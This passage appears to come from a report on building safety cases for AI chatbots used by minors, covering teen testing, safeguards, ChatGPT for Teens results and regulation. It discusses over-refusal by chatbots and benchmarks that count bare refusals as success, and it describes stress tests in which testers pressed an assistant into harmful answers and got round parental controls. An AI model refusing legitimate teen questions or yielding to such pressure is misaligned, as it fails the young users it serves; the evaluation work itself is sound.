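Practitioners also criticised answers that contained nothing forbidden. Some answers told a child to talk to a parent when the parent might be the problem. In the scenario with the 33-year-old partner, one practitioner said that the child wouldn't call a sexual assault line, because the name implies violence and the child doesn't see the relationship that way. Several practitioners thought the answers were too long for a child to read.

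Benchmarks can also be too strict about what children may ask. Cha and colleagues give the example of MinorBench, a 2025 test that may flag a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party. The question might be out of place in a classroom, but it's a sensible one for a teenager to ask.

The practitioners were alarmed when a chatbot stated how much of a drug would cause an overdose, or told a young person who had just failed a test where to find high bridges. They mostly wanted the chatbot to withhold the dangerous detail, ask what was going on and direct the child to a person who could help.

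The study is small, with only three to five practitioners per scenario on average, and they sometimes disagreed. One endorsed telling a child to speak to their mother, while another thought the same advice could be very dangerous. The researchers deliberately picked answers that differed from each other, so the study can't show how often chatbots refuse or give bad advice. It also records expert opinion, not what happened to any child. It gives a developer good reason to stop counting every refusal as a success, but it doesn't show how much harm refusals cause.

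OpenAI's main measure for disallowed content checks that an answer doesn't break its policies, so a bare refusal could pass. OpenAI separately tests whether its models refuse legitimate requests, but it doesn't break those results down by age. The hypothetical developer could have practitioners sort each answer to a simulated teenager into one of three grades: harmful, harmless but unhelpful, or helpful. It should report the unhelpful answers separately instead of counting them as successes.

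The developer also has to decide what to do when graders disagree. Suppose two practitioners grade 300 answers. Both call 15 of them harmful, and only one calls another 30 harmful. The developer can report a failure rate of between 5% and 15%, which is more informative than an average because it shows the disagreement.

### Adult testers and simulated teenagers

In most tests of this kind, adults or language models write the messages instead of teenagers, and Cha and colleagues note that the results often sound like adults writing prompts. A real 14-year-old may understate what is happening, misspell a drug's name or mention the important part in passing. One practitioner said that young people who suffer harm often play it down to protect themselves, and may back away when someone calls it "abuse". If simulated teenagers describe their problems more clearly than real ones would, the assistant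 will look better at spotting trouble than it is.

*The Watchtower Imperative* notes that red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognise a manipulative message that a child would take as friendly conversation. The paper recommends that developmental psychologists help run tests for young users and that specialists in ageing help run tests for older ones.

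A developer can check its simulated teenagers by mixing their messages with real ones that teenagers have agreed to share, then asking youth workers to pick out the fakes. If they can do so easily, the simulation needs more work.

Short tests can also miss a decline that appears in long conversations. OpenAI ran two kinds of self-harm test on GPT-5.6 Sol, neither described as specific to minors. On fixed conversations, where OpenAI grades only the final answer, Sol scored 0.934, almost the same as the previous model's 0.937. In long simulated conversations, where a hostile simulated user reacted to each reply, the share of acceptable messages fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for Sol, a statistically significant decline.

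Long simulations can also mislead. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, or the trial may have missed a rare problem. The figures also count messages, so they don't measure how many conversations contained a bad answer.

To assess the risks to minors, the hypothetical developer could run each scenario at several lengths, such as 5, 20 and 50 exchanges, and continue some of them over several simulated days with the assistant's memory on. If failures increase with length, the short tests underestimate the risk.

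### Testing with real minors

Testing with real teenagers would be realistic, but it would be wrong to let a distressed child talk to an untested assistant to see what happens. Even careful studies with minors often need a parent's consent, and Cha and colleagues point out that this tends to exclude the young people at highest risk. Children also hold back sensitive information if they doubt it will stay private. Parents can't simply answer for them, because parents and children may want different things from an AI system, particularly about privacy.

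Teenagers can still help with safer tasks. They could read several versions of a crisis message and say which helpline they would call, or point out slang the test writers got wrong. Young adults could describe what they would have typed at 15. Before any such session, the developer needs to arrange for a trained person to be present and plan what to do if a participant reveals that they are in danger. It should also tell participants in advance when it would have to break confidentiality.

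Practitioners can cover much of the rest, since they have seen a wide range of children in crisis. But they mainly meet young people who have reached a service, and a teenager who confides only in a chatbot may behave differently.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the developer runs 3,000 test conversations about self-harm with realistic simulated teenagers, and the assistant passes them all. The true failure rate might still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives, for small rates:

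*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (the statistical "rule of three"). A single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the graders notice every failure. If the developer made its 3,000 conversations by running 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the assistant always did the same thing in a given scenario, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. If the tests are independent but the graders miss half of all failures, the bound doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

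Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many such conversations take place. The developer can estimate this by multiplying four quantities, giving each a low and a high value. The figures here are invented.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users under 18 | 1 million | 1.4 million |
| Share who have a conversation about self-harm that week | 3% | 8% |
| Failure rate in those conversations | 0 | 0.1% |
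| Chance that a failure leads to a harmful event | 10% | 50% |

At the high end, 112,000 minors have such a conversation each week. The assistant fails 112 of them, and 56 suffer a harmful event, or 4 per 100,000 minors. At the low end, nobody is harmed. If the safety case allows at most 1 event per 100,000 minors a week from this hazard, 3,000 tests without a failure are not enough to show that the assistant meets the limit.

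The four quantities are unlikely to all be at their high values. The developer can get a more realistic range by drawing a random value for each, multiplying them, and repeating this thousands of times. The result still depends on guesses, particularly about how often a bad answer leads to harm, which test conversations can't measure.

To meet the limit even with the other three quantities at their high values, the developer would need to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 4,000, which takes 12,000 tests without a failure. Writing and grading these tests by hand would take 7,000 hours and cost $280,000, at the pay and working times assumed for the Brazilian test. Software could play the teenagers and do the first round of grading, but people would still need to check every conversation it flags and a random sample of the rest.

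Better information about the other quantities can also narrow the range. If monitoring showed that only 2% of minors discuss self-harm with the assistant in a given week, the 3,000 tests the developer has already run would be enough to meet the limit.

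## Changing safeguards and testing whether they work

Minors using the hypothetical assistant suffer 8 harmful events per 100,000 minors a week, and their growing share of users has pushed the overall rate to 1.84 per 100,000, above the limit of 1.5. The developer needs safeguards that lower both rates. Each safeguard also adds a claim to the safety case that could be false, such as "the crisis number connects" or "parents read the alerts".

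### Six kinds of safeguard

The table runs from the mildest option to the strongest.

| Safeguard | New claim | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Different default behaviour, such as more careful answers about dieting | The new answers do less harm, and users can't easily talk the assistant out of them | The same test conversations under the old and new defaults, including users who keep pushing |
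| Feature limits, such as no romantic roleplay | The feature contributed to the harm, and users can't get the same thing another way | Harm rates with and without the feature, and attempts to get round the limit |
| Crisis referral | The assistant recognises a crisis and names a service that the user can and will contact | Crisis conversations graded by clinicians, test calls, and surveys of users |
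| Parental alerts | The alert reaches a parent in time, and the parent responds safely | The share of accounts linked to a parent, timed tests, and interviews with families |
| A separate version for the group | The developer identifies most of the group, and the version is safer for them | Detection rates among minors who claim to be adults, and separate harm rates for detected and undetected minors |
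| Exclusion | Members of the group leave and don't end up somewhere worse | Counts of people who return under a new account, and surveys of former users |

A developer can apply the mild options, such as changing defaults or improving crisis referrals, to every user, so they work even for a teenager who registered as an adult. The last three options do nothing for a minor whom the developer fails to identify.

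Parental alerts depend on the longest chain of events. Suppose 100 minors on the invented assistant are in crisis. The developer's classifier detects 88 of them, and 22 of those, a quarter, have linked their account to a parent's. If the alert arrives in time for half of the 22, and four in five of those parents respond well, about nine of the 100 get help this way. Teenagers can also undo the link, though in ChatGPT, OpenAI notifies the parent when that happens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. Helping nine children is still a good reason to have alerts, but a safety case that relied mainly on alerts would be weak.

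### What ChatGPT for Teens promised

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17. It is the most prominent example so far of a separate version for minors, although the Youth AI Safety Institute points out that it is not a separate app or model. It consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for certain accounts. It therefore combines several of the milder safeguards, and each needs its own evidence.

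Teenagers get content limits by default and can't turn them off. The limits cover self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual or graphic material. OpenAI also said ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Other features remind teenagers to take breaks and warn them before they upload sensitive images.

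For schoolwork, Study mode offers hints and questions instead of answers, and reminders steer teenagers towards it when they seem to be trying to skip the work. Parents who link their accounts can block ChatGPT at certain times (Quiet Hours) or make Study mode the default at others (Study Hours). They also receive alerts when OpenAI believes a child may be in serious danger. OpenAI had already extended these alerts in July, when it said it would notify parents of teenagers who broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

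OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August, but the Institute found that they didn't go live until 10 September. A developer shouldn't count a safeguard in its safety case until it is running.

### The test before and after launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since 13 July, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before 18 August and half between 25 August and 28 September. In October it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the service until the protections worked.

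The most useful part is a set of 390 mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| The answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
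| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that needed one, a poor result but only slightly worse than before. If the testers ran each prompt once in each period, chance could easily explain the three-point fall. The ten-point falls are less likely to be due to chance.

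The averages don't show how much the answers changed on particular topics. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of answers about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, while for drug use it rose from 4% to 58%. A missing hotline isn't always a mistake, because the psychiatrists had asked for some crisis resource and a doctor might suit a depressed teenager better. Leaving a hotline out of an answer about suicide is much harder to defend.

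Answers also became about half as long, which the Institute welcomed. But they used more clinical vocabulary, and on matched prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Nearly all of ChatGPT's answers to the crisis prompts had included at least one question, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did after the launch. A developer that measured only length would have recorded the new answers as an improvement.

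Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused direct requests for romantic and sexual roleplay, and generally didn't supply self-harm methods or help hide an eating disorder. It had also refused the roleplay before the launch, so that refusal wasn't an improvement in the new version.

ChatGPT's friend-like behaviour barely changed. Testers ran 168 prompts about friendship and growing up, and many answers were almost identical before and after. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it told them both times that they didn't have to stop. Common Sense Media noted soon after the launch that teenagers can also turn up the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings.

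The homework protections did worse than before. Outside Study mode, the new reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still did the assignment in all 80 of them, compared with about 80% before the launch. During Study Hours, a teenager could leave Study mode by deleting a short tag from the message. OpenAI confirmed that this was deliberate, because it had designed Study Hours to be flexible (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). The two sides agree on what the product does but disagree about the claim. Study mode is the default during Study Hours, but many parents would assume they had been promised that a teenager couldn't get answers during those hours, which is false.

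### How far to trust the test

The Institute acknowledges that the main weakness in its design is that one round of testing followed the other, so any change to the underlying model would look like an effect of the teen version. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI updated ChatGPT in early August and introduced its GPT-6 models in September. Shorter answers with fewer hotlines might have come from a new model and affected adults as well. The cause makes no difference to a family, but a developer needs to know it to decide which safeguard to repair.

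The testers also ran hundreds of crisis prompts through the same accounts with ChatGPT's memory on, so earlier conversations may have affected later answers. The Institute didn't calculate how often its raters agreed.

OpenAI told Fried that the tests didn't reflect how the safeguards work in practice, and that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. That increase wouldn't necessarily contradict the Institute's findings. If more teenagers joined, or more of them discussed suicide, ChatGPT would display more hotlines even if it missed a larger share of crises. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what share of the conversations that needed a referral got one.

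OpenAI also said that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. The Institute's test of accounts registered to adults therefore shows only that detection can take more than a week.

The Institute's parent, Common Sense Media, is an advocacy group, so it has an interest in finding faults. It had also worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure, and it receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). These ties could bias it in either direction. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct factual errors, but had no say over the findings. The counts are more reliable than the overall rating, which depends on how much risk the Institute thinks a teenager should face.

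### The dispute over parental alerts

The Institute's testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. The only alerts, four in total, came from two older accounts that testers had used for weeks of crisis prompts, and one arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is.

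OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the testing may have finished too soon. It added this requirement to its help page only after seeing the draft. The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for more, but did not say how many of each.

In a second test in October, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, another advocacy group, linked four accounts registered to 13-year-olds with parents' accounts and waited at least a day before asking about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that the British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide, but the American and Canadian parents had still received none five days after testing ended.

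Neither explanation fits all four accounts. Two accounts with little history triggered alerts almost immediately, which contradicts the Institute's theory. The other two had been linked for long enough and still triggered none, so the linking delay can't be the only problem. Four accounts are also far too few to estimate how often alerts work. With two successes in four, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

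The Center also judged 41% of ChatGPT's first answers harmful, rising to 82% after testers pressed for up to 20 more minutes. These results are much worse than the Institute's finding on self-harm methods, but the two groups used different prompts and standards. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often an ordinary teenager gets a dangerous answer.

Not every missing alert is a failure, either. In one of the Institute's scenarios, a 14-year-old lives with an abusive father and says that contacting him would put her in danger. Her mother is dead, so an alert might go to her father. According to Brinsa, trained reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to contact a parent. A reviewer who decided against it in this case might have been right, provided that someone found her other help.

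The hypothetical developer can avoid most of this argument by testing each step separately. It can create linked test accounts, wait for the link to become active, and record whether the classifier flagged the conversation, what the reviewer decided, and when the alert arrived. It would need about 60 tests without a failure to claim that fewer than 5% of such alerts fail. It should also tell parents about any delay before they rely on the feature.

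### What the protections achieve in the invented example

Suppose the invented developer builds its own teen version, and testing suggests that it cuts minors' harm rate from 8 to 2 per 100,000 a week. Only the 88% whom age prediction detects will get it, and the other 12% still face a rate of 8. The average for minors is

0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 8 = 2.72

and with minors at 12% of users, the overall rate is

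0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 2.72 ≈ 1.21

The overall rate falls from 1.84 to 1.21, back within its limit of 1.5. Harmful events among minors fall from 96 a week to about 33. The classifier misses only an eighth of minors, but about a third of the remaining events happen to them.

| Arrangement | Minors' harm rate | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No new protections | 8 | 1.84 |
| Teen version reaches 88% of minors | 2.72 | 1.21 |
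| As above, but a tenth of the detected minors return as adults | 3.25 | 1.27 |
| Teen version reaches every minor | 2 | 1.12 |
| Teen version reaches 88%, plus safer defaults for everyone | 2.48 | 1.09 |

The third row accounts for teenagers who dislike the restrictions and open a new account with a false age. If a tenth of the detected minors do this and the classifier misses them the second time, the protected share drops to about 79%.

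In the last row, better crisis responses for all users cut the rate from 8 to 6 for undetected minors and from 1 to 0.9 for adults. This lowers the overall rate by more than perfect age detection would, because it helps nearly 9 million people who would not get the teen version. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer should improve its defaults for everyone before it spends heavily on detecting the last few teenagers.

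If the safety case also sets a limit of 1.5 for each group, the overall rate of 2.72 for minors is still too high. Better detection alone can't fix this, because protected minors have a rate of 2. With detection at 88%, the developer would have to lower the rate for protected minors to about 0.6 or set a higher limit for minors.

### How Character.AI excluded minors from open-ended chat

Character.AI took the strongest option for its main feature, open-ended chat, by ending it for under-18s. Its troubles over young users had become public in October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. He had spent months in intimate conversations with its characters, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. The company announced the change in late October 2025. It first limited under-18s to two hours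 of chat a day, then stopped their chats altogether by 25 November. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with characters.

The company does not seem to have published how many teenagers left, how many passed as adults or how many moved to another companion app. Nobody appears to have measured whether they were safer afterwards. A safety case for excluding teenagers needs those figures, because removing them from one product protects them only if they come to less harm overall.

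Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It said in court filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The evidence doesn't establish that turning away its young users caused the bankruptcy.

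In the invented example, exclusion could backfire. If the developer bars the 88% of minors it detects and they all stop using chatbots, the average harm rate across the original group falls to 0.96, compared with 2.72 with the teen version. But if more than a quarter of those barred move to another assistant that is as dangerous as this one was before the new protections, the group is worse off than with the teen version.

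### Teenagers who lose a companion

The best evidence on what such a loss means to young people comes from their online posts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied teenagers' reliance on AI companions through Reddit. It started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, used keyword searches and a language model to find those that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of them.

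Users said companions comforted them and let them rehearse difficult conversations. They also described becoming dependent, neglecting schoolwork and replacing friends with companions. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt or grief. Some users lost a source of support when platforms changed or became unavailable, and some left because they objected to face checks.

The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers selected posts partly for words that suggested attachment, distress or attempts to quit, so contented and indifferent users are mostly missing. People who post about losing a companion are also likely to be the ones who minded most. Nobody verified the writers' ages, but in a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts the software labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, and it found 74% of those it should have.

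But the developer needs to know that such users exist, because a restriction may harm them most. A teenager who depends on the assistant could benefit more than anyone from a safer version, but a sudden ban could also do that teenager the most harm. Namvarpour and colleagues cite work recommending that users get notice, help with the transition and a way to keep their chat history. The invented developer could announce a restriction a month ahead, put heavy users in touch with a human service before the restriction takes effect, and keep crisis referrals available even to people it has locked out.

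### Costs to adults and privacy

The teen version also restricts adults whom the developer's classifier wrongly flags as minors, 440,000 of them when minors make up 12% of users. Over four weeks, the protections prevent about 253 harmful events among minors, so roughly 1,700 adults are restricted for each event prevented. Most of these adults would probably accept more careful answers about suicide to help protect minors, but many would object to losing fiction with violent scenes or having to submit a photograph of their face to get it back.

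The developer can reduce the burden on adults by basing each restriction on how sure it is of the user's age. It might apply crisis protections whenever a user could be under 18, and restrict milder material only when the classifier is fairly confident that the user is a minor. Teenagers whom the classifier misses or is unsure about would then get more of the protections against serious harm, and most adults would keep access to the milder material.

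Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against blanket bans and age verification, which in her view copy approaches that have already failed on social media. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But in the tests of ChatGPT for Teens, the parental alerts she would presumably favour were among the least reliable features. Her argument against exclusion is stronger, because exclusion takes homework help away from millions of teenagers to protect a smaller number from harm.

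Parental alerts also reduce teenagers' privacy. A teenager who knows a parent may hear about a conversation might stop asking about suicide, or ask a different chatbot. The number of flagged conversations would then fall, which the developer could mistake for improvement. The developer can tell teenagers plainly what triggers an alert and what the parent will see, then ask them in anonymous surveys whether they now hold back.

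Safeguards that store sensitive data create risks that can outlast the company. Brinsa reports that the lead bidder for Character.AI's app has offered $10 million for a package that includes users' chats, and that the deal depends on a court order allowing the transfer without asking users again. A developer that excludes minors should therefore let them export their conversations and then delete its copies, unless the law requires keeping them.

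### Testing a safeguard before launch

Before launch, the developer should run the same test conversations with the safeguard on and off, using the same model on the same day. This avoids the uncertainty in the Institute's results. Each conversation should start from a fresh account, unless the test is about memory, and graders shouldn't know whether the safeguard was on.

It also needs tests of whether people can easily bypass the safeguard. The Institute's testers bypassed Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone, which many 13-year-olds could work out. A few teenagers, given an afternoon and a small reward for each method they found, would test a parental control better than a team of security engineers. The risk to them is low because the task involves no distressing conversations.

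Safeguards can interfere with one another, so the developer has to test them together as well as separately. A rule that shortens answers may remove the sentence with the hotline, and a rule against sounding like a friend may remove the question about whether the user is safe. Clinicians should list in advance what a good answer must contain, and the developer should check for every item on the list after any change to style.

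### Testing it after launch

Only real use can show whether the harm rate falls. The most reliable method is to introduce the safeguard in random order. The developer could give the teen version to a randomly chosen half of the 1,056,000 detected minors in the first week and to the rest a week later. If the protections work as expected, the first half would suffer about 11 harmful events that week and the other half about 42, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

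Deliberately delaying a protection raises an ethical problem, but most companies introduce features gradually anyway, and choosing the order at random adds no further delay. Small effects are harder to measure, however. If the protections cut the rate only from 8 to 7, the developer would need about five months to detect the difference reliably, and it would be hard to justify leaving half the teenagers unprotected for that long. The developer can then protect everyone and rely on graded samples of conversations.

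The developer must keep counting all users in the group it first assigned them to. If distressed teenagers leave the protected version in large numbers, the harm rate among those who stay will fall even if the protections do nothing. In follow-up surveys, the developer can ask both groups the same questions, including whether they now use another chatbot and whether they have found help elsewhere. If new adult accounts open on minors' devices soon after a restriction begins, the minors may be evading it.

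### When to roll a safeguard back

As with its limits on harm, the developer should decide before launch what would make it withdraw a safeguard. Suppose three-quarters of answers to users in crisis contain a suitable referral before launch. The developer grades 1,000 answers to these users before launch and another 1,000 each week afterwards, and withdraws the safeguard if the share with a suitable referral falls by five percentage points or more. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about once in 200 weeks.

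A developer should act on some faults after a single case. If a crisis number connects to the wrong service, or an alert goes to a parent whom the child has named as an abuser, the developer should stop that part of the system the same day and find out how many other people the fault affected.

A restriction that does no damage but has no measurable benefit should also end. Keeping it would restrict adults for nothing, and parents who believed it worked might supervise their children less. In this case the developer can wait until the agreed trial period ends, since keeping an unnecessary limit for a few more weeks does less harm than removing a useful one too early.

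A developer should be able to roll back one component without returning teenagers to the adult version. If it can switch each component separately, it can restore the old style of crisis answer and keep the limits on sexual content. It should retest the old component before restoring it, because the model or the users may have changed since that component last ran. If the old component also fails the tests, the developer should send users who raise the affected topic straight to human help while it builds a replacement.

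## Reviews after launch and outside checks

The hypothetical developer already has alarms for changes in its users and tests for each new release. Both can fail without anyone noticing, so it also needs reviews on a fixed schedule, say, every three months. These reviews can't replace weekly monitoring, but they let staff check what the alarms depend on, such as the classifier's error rates, and look for users nobody thought to track.

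### A quarterly review in practice

Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice sensibly separates four jobs: managing the risk, monitoring the people who manage it, assuring the board that the process works, and overseeing the whole arrangement.

At the invented developer, the chief risk officer chairs the review and has no responsibility for growth. The head of product attends, along with the three people named in the record of assumptions (the heads of youth safety, crisis response and international products) and the analyst who prepared the figures. A child psychiatrist and a crisis counsellor from outside the company also take part. An internal auditor observes and reports separately to the board.

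The chair can order an interim protection the same day. The head of product can appeal to the board's risk committee, but the protection stays in place during the appeal. Only the committee can raise a limit, which keeps that decision away from people whose targets depend on it.

The analyst circulates the figures a week before the meeting. The example below uses invented figures for the second review after the teen version launched. Harm rates are weekly events per 100,000 users in each group.

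| Figure | Previous review | This review | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users under 18 | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Share of minors the classifier detects | 88% | 80% | None set |
| Harm rate for minors | 2.72 | 3.20 | 3 |
| Harm rate for adults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Overall harm rate | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.5 |
| Flagged conversations unread after 24 hours | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2% |
| Conversations in the most common untested language | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |

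The limit on the share of minors has risen from 5% to 20% because the teen version has reduced the risk that each additional minor adds. The limit on minors' harm rate is 3, which is higher than the limit for adults, and the developer has had to justify the difference in writing.

Only the harm rate for minors is over its limit. Weekly monitoring hadn't caught the rise because chance moves that rate by about half a point in a single week. With three months of data, the plausible range is about 2.9 to 3.5. The true rate could still be just under the limit of 3, so someone at the meeting will probably suggest waiting another quarter to be sure. The developer can prevent that argument by deciding in advance to compare the central estimate with the limit.

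The second row explains the rise. The harm rate is still 2 for minors in the teen version and 8 for those the classifier misses, but the classifier now misses 20% of minors, up from 12%. The number of undetected minors has nearly doubled, from 144,000 to 280,000. Nobody had written down the assumption that the detection rate would stay at 88%, so nobody had set a limit for it.

Next, each person responsible for an assumption says whether it is true, false or unknown, and gives the date of the latest evidence. To find harm that the record doesn't cover, the group then reads a sample of complaints, reports from parents and teachers, new lawsuits, and some of the alarms that staff dismissed as false. The outside clinicians are most useful here, since they may recognise a pattern in complaints that the product team has treated as separate problems.

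The minutes should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. For this meeting they might read:

- User description, version 5: minors are 14% of weekly users, according to the corrected classifier count and a survey.
- Claim that no longer holds: minors suffer fewer than 3 harmful events per 100,000 a week.
- Cause: the classifier misses more 16- and 17-year-olds than it did three months ago.
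- Order: from tomorrow, apply the teen crisis protections to every account whose owner might be a minor. Retrain the classifier within six weeks.
- New assumption: the classifier detects at least 85% of minors. The head of youth safety is responsible.
- Dissent: the head of product thinks the order will affect too many adults, and asks for a count of them in two weeks.

### Reviews that European and British rules require

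Under the EU Code, a developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

The first exception cancels the scheduled update when the model stays the same and only its users change. The developer would still have to update the report after a material change in use, but it would have to notice the change without a six-monthly deadline. Each report must also describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. A breakdown of users would fit there, although the Code doesn't require ages or countries.

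The Code's deadlines for serious incidents are much shorter. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The first report must identify the victim or affected group and the chain of events. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

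The Code sets no minimum number of deaths, so these deadlines could apply to a single suicide. That would extend the Code beyond its usual concern with systemic risk to an individual harm, although signatories agree to interpret the whole Code with systemic risk in mind. The final report must include any related pattern found through monitoring, such as near misses. Several reports about the same age group would be good evidence that a safety case had overlooked that group, but the evidence would come only after people had been hurt.

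In Britain, Ofcom expects providers to review their risk assessments at least once a year. This is less frequent than the European schedule, but the review is still due when the product hasn't changed.

### California's yearly report

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Operators must state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

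The report may include "only the information listed", so it can't give the number of users. Suppose the invented assistant makes 400,000 referrals one year and 800,000 the next. It might have twice as many users, or the same users might be in greater distress. Its classifier might also have improved, or become worse and started referring people who are writing a sad story. Readers couldn't tell from the published data which explanation was right. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but it doesn't require them to report what they measure.

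### Which California bills became law

In 2026, California legislators considered two bills that went much further. AB 2023, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2026), moved to the inactive file on 30 August and did not become law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the other bill, SB 1119, on 10 September, after the Senate had passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI supported SB 1119 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

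The bill no longer includes the yearly risk assessments and yearly audits. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes the June draft, and the California Legislature (2026) page for the bill has the text that replaced it.

| | June draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
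| What it covers | The likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and children's known vulnerabilities | The operator's methods and results for each type of harm to children |
| Independent audit | Every year | By 1 January 2029, then every two years, and before any modification that raises the risk to children |
| Access to the audit | The attorney general, and approved researchers under confidentiality agreements | A summary for the attorney general, who can demand the full report for cause, and a shorter summary for the public |

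A "substantial modification" is an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. If minors rose from 2% to 12% of users while the software stayed the same, the law would not require a new risk assessment. A company that releases several major versions a year may do more assessments than the yearly rule would have required, but one that does not change a popular product could do none.

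The drafts also came closer than the final law to requiring evidence about real users. The July draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would have made operators consider "empirical data from actual use". Under the final law, an operator can base its assessment on benchmarks and simulated conversations, but it must explain why if it uses only public benchmarks.

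The audits check whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. These rules protect strongly against a dishonest audit but less so against an out-of-date one, because an operator could follow every policy correctly while relying on an old description of its users. Until 2032, the audit rules exempt operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a companion app with millions of teenage users could earn far less than that.

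Adam's Law may do more for monitoring through its age rules. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that app operators will largely determine age from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, placing the user in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. They think the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, since a chatbot can count as a companion even if its maker didn't intend it to.

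A developer that stored only the weekly totals from these signals would have a regular, if imperfect, count of minors among its Californian app users. Operators will need another method for browser users, and self-declared age would not be enough under the state's proposed regulations. A developer that gives every user the protections meant for children doesn't need to determine ages, but it also loses this source of data.

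The law creates other evidence that a review could use. Operators that admit children must give outsiders a way to report incidents. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years and notify a parent if practicable. But in an imminent crisis, an operator doesn't always have to alert a parent, as Lecher's report suggests, and can instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

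### What regulators and courts have obtained

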